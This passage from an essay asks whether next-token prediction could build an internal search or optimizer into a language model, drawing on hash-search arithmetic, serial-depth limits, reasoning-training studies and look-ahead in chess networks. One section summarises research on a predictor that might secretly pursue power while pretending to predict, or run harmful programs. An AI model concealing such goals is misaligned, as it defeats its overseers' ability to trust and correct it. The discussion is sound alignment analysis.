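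Prediction training probably contributed less directly. A model that has learned to predict papers on algebra and cryptanalysis, which are far more learnable than ciphertext, has learned material useful for finding attacks. But developers also train models by reinforcement learning, and these sources don't include enough information to separate the two contributions. Even less is public about the December discoveries. The companies say only that their researchers found the weaknesses while testing what unreleased models could do.

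## Which hard targets could reward a search inside the model

In those cryptography projects, people gave the models a goal and plenty of opportunity to search. The inner optimizer claim is that prediction training alone could build a search into a model's weights, because a model must become an optimizer to predict one.

The page of hashes would not reward a search inside the model. A predictor can reach the lowest feasible loss on the inputs, and be almost certain that each one will pass the check, without hashing any candidates. It can also expect the next Bitcoin block in about ten minutes without mining. A copy of either search would not help the predictor, because it couldn't finish one.

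A search inside a model, or *inner search*, lowers the loss only if it succeeds often enough. Its success rate depends on how many candidates there are and how many the model can try.

### What a small search would save

Suppose each line of a text gives a hash and then its input, which the writer drew at random from 2^k options. A model that can hash q candidates before it predicts will find the input with probability q/2^k. Since it can check every candidate, it can give a match a probability close to 1, which saves all k bits. If it finds no match, ruling out the failures helps very little. The average saving is therefore about

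k × q/2^k bits per line

until q reaches 2^k, after which it stays at k.

| k | Possible inputs | Saving with 1,000 trials | Saving with 1,000,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.8 bits | 10 bits |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.019 bits | 19.1 bits |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 0.000000036 bits | 0.000036 bits |

Training lowers the average loss over all text, so these savings count only in proportion to how often such lines occur. If one such line occurs per million tokens, saving 9.8 bits on it lowers the average loss by about 0.00001 bits per token.

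The search also takes up part of the model. A SHA-256 circuit has on the order of 100,000 logic gates, so 1,000 trials side by side need about 100 million. Suppose each gate takes one weight, and that the same 100 million weights could otherwise lower the loss on ordinary text by 0.0005 bits per token. For k = 10, the search lowers the loss by at least that much if there is at least one such line for every 20,000 tokens. For k = 20, it needs one line for every 38 tokens, but a single hash is longer than that if each character is a token. For k = 40, it would need about 14,000 lines per token, which is impossible. A model could save weights by testing different candidates at different positions in the text, since every position uses the same weights, but no realistic saving would make the search worthwhile for k = 40.

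Even for k = 10, a search may not be the most efficient solution. If the same 1,024 inputs keep coming up, the model can memorize their hashes with far fewer weights than a search would need, as it can with popular passwords. A search is worth having only when memorizing them won't work, for example because every line has its own salt.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues, gives some support for weighting by frequency. They propose that networks learn skills in separate chunks, starting with the most often used, and show that this would explain why loss falls as a power law as models grow. They confirmed the prediction on artificial datasets.

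So if prediction training rewards searches at all, it should reward short ones that are useful in a lot of text and whose answers are too varied to memorize. Examples are finding a word that fits both the rhyme and the meaning of a line, and spotting a checkmate in two moves. Partial success also has to improve prediction, as in chess, where a model that looks one move further ahead predicts slightly better.

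### How much a model can compute before each token

A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only limited work before it has to predict. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as depth, the length of the longest chain of simple operations in which each has to wait for the one before. Adding up n numbers counts as about log₂ n steps, because a network can add many pairs at once. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the smallest, with 1 billion weights, has a depth of at most 4,490 steps, and the largest, with 27 billion, has at most 11,662, a limit only about 2.6 times as high. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and finds that depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly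 in recent years.

Depth limits some searches more than others. The trials in a preimage search don't depend on each other, so a wide network could run many at once, although each trial must go through SHA-256's 64 rounds in order. In planning, the value of one step often depends on what comes after it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard form of planning under uncertainty, even though ordinary programs can solve it in polynomial time. They expect a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. The result applies to problems that grow without limit, so it can't be used to calculate how far ahead a particular model can plan.

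Extra tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, even when the tokens are meaningless. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Claude Opus 4.5 answered fairly easy competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. Adding filler text, such as a row of numbers, before the answer raised its score from 45% to 51%.

Other designs allow much longer chains. DiffusionGemma produces text by revising it repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at up to 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the limit for the corresponding ordinary model, if people cannot tell from its intermediate drafts what it is computing. If they can, the ratio falls to 1.1. Even if 28.6 times the depth allowed 28.6 times as many trials, it would extend a preimage search by less than five bits.

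### Reasoning before prediction

A model can also do more work by writing out its reasoning before it predicts. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-weight model to do this on 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. They used a smaller model to skip tokens that were easy to predict. At each remaining token, the larger model wrote eight separate chains of reasoning, each ending in a guess. A guess earned a reward of 1 if it matched the text and 0 if it didn't.

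| Share of next tokens guessed correctly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The trained model improved enough to roughly match one with 32 billion weights, but even with long reasoning it missed three quarters of the hard tokens.

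Rewarding reasoning when it precedes a correct guess doesn't suit infeasible targets well. A guess at the first character of a hexadecimal hash is right one time in sixteen whatever reasoning comes before it, so training would sometimes reward worthless reasoning. Choosing which tokens to train on by the model's uncertainty makes this worse, because it would select every hash in the text.

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward closer to the log loss. The reward is the increase in the log-probability of the actual next token, compared with a slightly older version of the model that predicts without reasoning. On average, it equals the reduction in log loss, the same saving as in the hash calculation. If the older version already gives each hexadecimal character a probability of 1/16, no feasible reasoning can get more than a negligible average reward, and reasoning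 that makes the model overconfident gets a negative one.

The method works well on ordinary text. With the same amount of computation, a 1.7-billion-weight model averaged 43.4% on mathematics and science benchmarks after this training, compared with 38.0% after more next-token prediction. The next-token version had seen 35 times as much text. Raising the reasoning limit from 64 to 2,048 tokens increased the average from 11.5% to 42.17%, but doubling it to 4,096 increased the average only to 42.21%.

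Later methods vary what the model has to predict and where it reasons. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason before predicting a whole segment of text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) trains a model to imitate a teacher's reasoning about the text, then rewards reasoning that leads to good continuations. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, describes LoopRPT, which applies the same idea to reasoning in the model's internal activations, which people can't read directly.

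None of this helps much with the hash of a random input. A model can search all the inputs only if q is at least 2^k, so doubling the reasoning adds one bit to the k it can search, and a thousand times as much adds about ten. Writing out a single SHA-256 trial takes about 1,400 characters, which would use up a large part of a 2,048-token limit. A model that could run programs on a laptop at ten million trials a second would search an input space of just under 40 bits in a day, far short of 128.

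Reasoning helps far more when the work grows slowly with the size of the problem. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained transformers to give the parity of 50 bits, using text in which only a few examples showed the steps. Accuracy was still at chance after next-token training. When reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, the models wrote longer responses and accuracy rose. With the steps written out, a 50-bit parity takes about 50 easy updates, one per bit, whereas each additional bit doubles the work of a preimage search.

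### What the remaining loss on ordinary text requires

Hashes are rare, so the case for a search inside the model depends mostly on ordinary writing. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an influential essay from 2020, the writer Gwern argued that the deepest abilities matter in the last part of the loss. A model first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, then what a passage is about. After that, it can improve only by getting facts, motives and arguments right. Few tokens depend on these, so a small drop in average loss could reflect a large gain in ability.

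Some later evidence fits this. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models performed at chance on certain tasks until their training loss fell below a threshold, even while they were improving on other tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most modern AI methods use abilities that come from training a predictor.

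Loss is an unreliable guide to ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that OpenAI's published figures show little change in this loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, though a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. Most of the progress over that period came from later training, including learning to reason. The loss has fallen considerably since GPT-5.3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as the best models' ability overall. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning.

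Comparisons with people show that a model can have a very low loss without deep abilities. In the 2022 experiments in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, 60 people made 18,530 guesses about the next token of web pages and got 29% right, while GPT-3 got 49%. None of the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored above 32%. In a second experiment, people judged which of two tokens was more likely to come next, and even a two-layer toy model did better. The scoring penalized people for poorly calibrated probabilities, which probably exaggerated the gap. The two-layer model is better than people at guessing word choice and sentence structure, which make up much of the task, but it doesn't understand the web better than they do.

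Newer studies attribute part of this advantage to rare words and fine distinctions. Psychologists measure how predictable a word is with the *cloze task*, in which people fill in the next word of a sentence. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, compared these answers with language models' probabilities as predictors of how much effort a word takes to process. The models' probabilities did better, partly because they could distinguish words with similar meanings and give realistic probabilities to uncommon ones, while a few dozen volunteers' answers are too coarse for either. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports that larger models also come closer to people's actual answers, so scale doesn't only improve estimates for rare words.

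The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of Gwern's argument. Some of the remaining loss depends on deep abilities, but nobody knows how much, and a model can also lower its loss by learning more about spelling, style and word choice.

### Thinking to predict people, or by predicting people

If a model learns to reason, the reasoning could come from copying what people write. Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting it. One can ask a model directly how a news story will turn out, or have it predict what someone would say while thinking through the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that work for the same reasons they worked for people.

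Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A model has absorbed a great deal about news stories that no person could put into words, which favours the direct method. For most economically useful work, he thought copying people's steps would be more effective. A sufficiently capable model would gain almost nothing from the copied steps except a little extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models became that capable, so experiments have to settle which method works better.

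Before Dong and colleagues trained it, their model predicted hard tokens far better directly than after written reasoning, 20.4% against 1.4%. The gap is so large that the model was probably just not used to reasoning about the next token. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, reasoning raised the same model's score from 48.4% to 68.9%. The comparison isn't a clean test of copying from people, because the model had learned its reasoning from another model trained with reinforcement learning.

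A model can also search in its written reasoning, by listing candidate answers and rejecting them. People can read much of that search, and it doesn't have to fit into one pass through the layers. The claim about an inner optimizer concerns searches that happen between one token and the next.

### What a predictor might contain

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list nine things a language model might be internally. These range from a loose collection of rules of thumb, through a model of the world that produces predictions, to an agent that only pretends to predict because it wants power. The researchers doubt that rules of thumb would be enough for very capable models, since predicting people "should require some degree of optimization". Because people also plan far ahead, the researchers expect a good predictor to contain the machinery for long-term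 planning.

They think a model would by default use this machinery only to predict others. Training on the next token doesn't directly reward a model for pursuing anything over the long term. Prediction is also a simple goal to represent, so they think a predictor is less likely to end up with a hidden goal than a model trained to satisfy human preferences. But they worry that further training, especially reinforcement learning, could repurpose the machinery to choose the model's own actions. They also worry that a predictor might search over programs to solve a hard problem and end up running one with harmful aims. As a partial remedy, they suggest leaving long searches to written reasoning, so that no single pass is powerful enough to search over whole programs.

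A predictor's limited computation restricts how much it can search. A mathematician may look for the key step of a proof for months, but a model has one pass through its layers for each token. If it can't repeat the search, its best option is to predict the notation and style and spread its probability over the possible steps. It can more easily reproduce people's quick choices, such as which word to use or whether to accept an offer. Predicting people may therefore require some optimization, as Hubinger and colleagues say, but far less than the people themselves carried out.

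### Short searches in trained networks

Chess provides the clearest evidence that a network can learn to look ahead. The network in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, like that of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns to predict the output of an optimizer: the moves that a much longer search will prefer. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested Leela's network on puzzles that are hard to solve without considering future moves, and found that it represents good moves up to three turns ahead, counting both players' turns. When they altered the network's information about the squares involved in those future moves, its choice of move changed, so it was using that information.

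*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extends this work to longer plans and alternative moves. The alternatives matter because a search has to compare candidate moves, while a network that represents only one future line might be reproducing a memorized pattern. The network seems to have learned a short look-ahead rather than the whole search whose results it predicts, as the estimate of the required computation would suggest.

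The network's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network finds the right move partway through its layers but then chooses a different one. The look-ahead still works on these puzzles, but learned preferences about what good moves usually look like override it.

Networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, also form plans. Researchers have found internal states that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve a level. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how one such network stores a path and extends it. But these networks were trained by reinforcement learning, not by predicting text, and they are recurrent, so they can keep working on the same plan over many steps.

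The evidence from language models is weaker. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that tried to read future tokens from a model's activations. One study could predict tokens up to four positions ahead in GPT-2, but only from some layers. Another found little information about future tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones. These results show that a model has information about what comes later, but not that it compared several continuations against a goal.

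Ordinary next-token training may fail to teach a model even the searches it has enough compute to run. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) trained language models to run their internal states several steps ahead before choosing a visible token. On Sudoku and similar planning tasks, these models did better than models trained only to predict the next token.

A model given room for hidden reasoning may not use it to search. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model trained to produce a series of internal "thoughts" before each move. Reinforcement learning then raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. But experiments that interfered with the thoughts found no evidence that the model relied on their content, either before or after the reinforcement learning. Removing the thoughts made its play only slightly worse. Most of the improvement came from changes to the weights, not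 from reasoning in the hidden thoughts.
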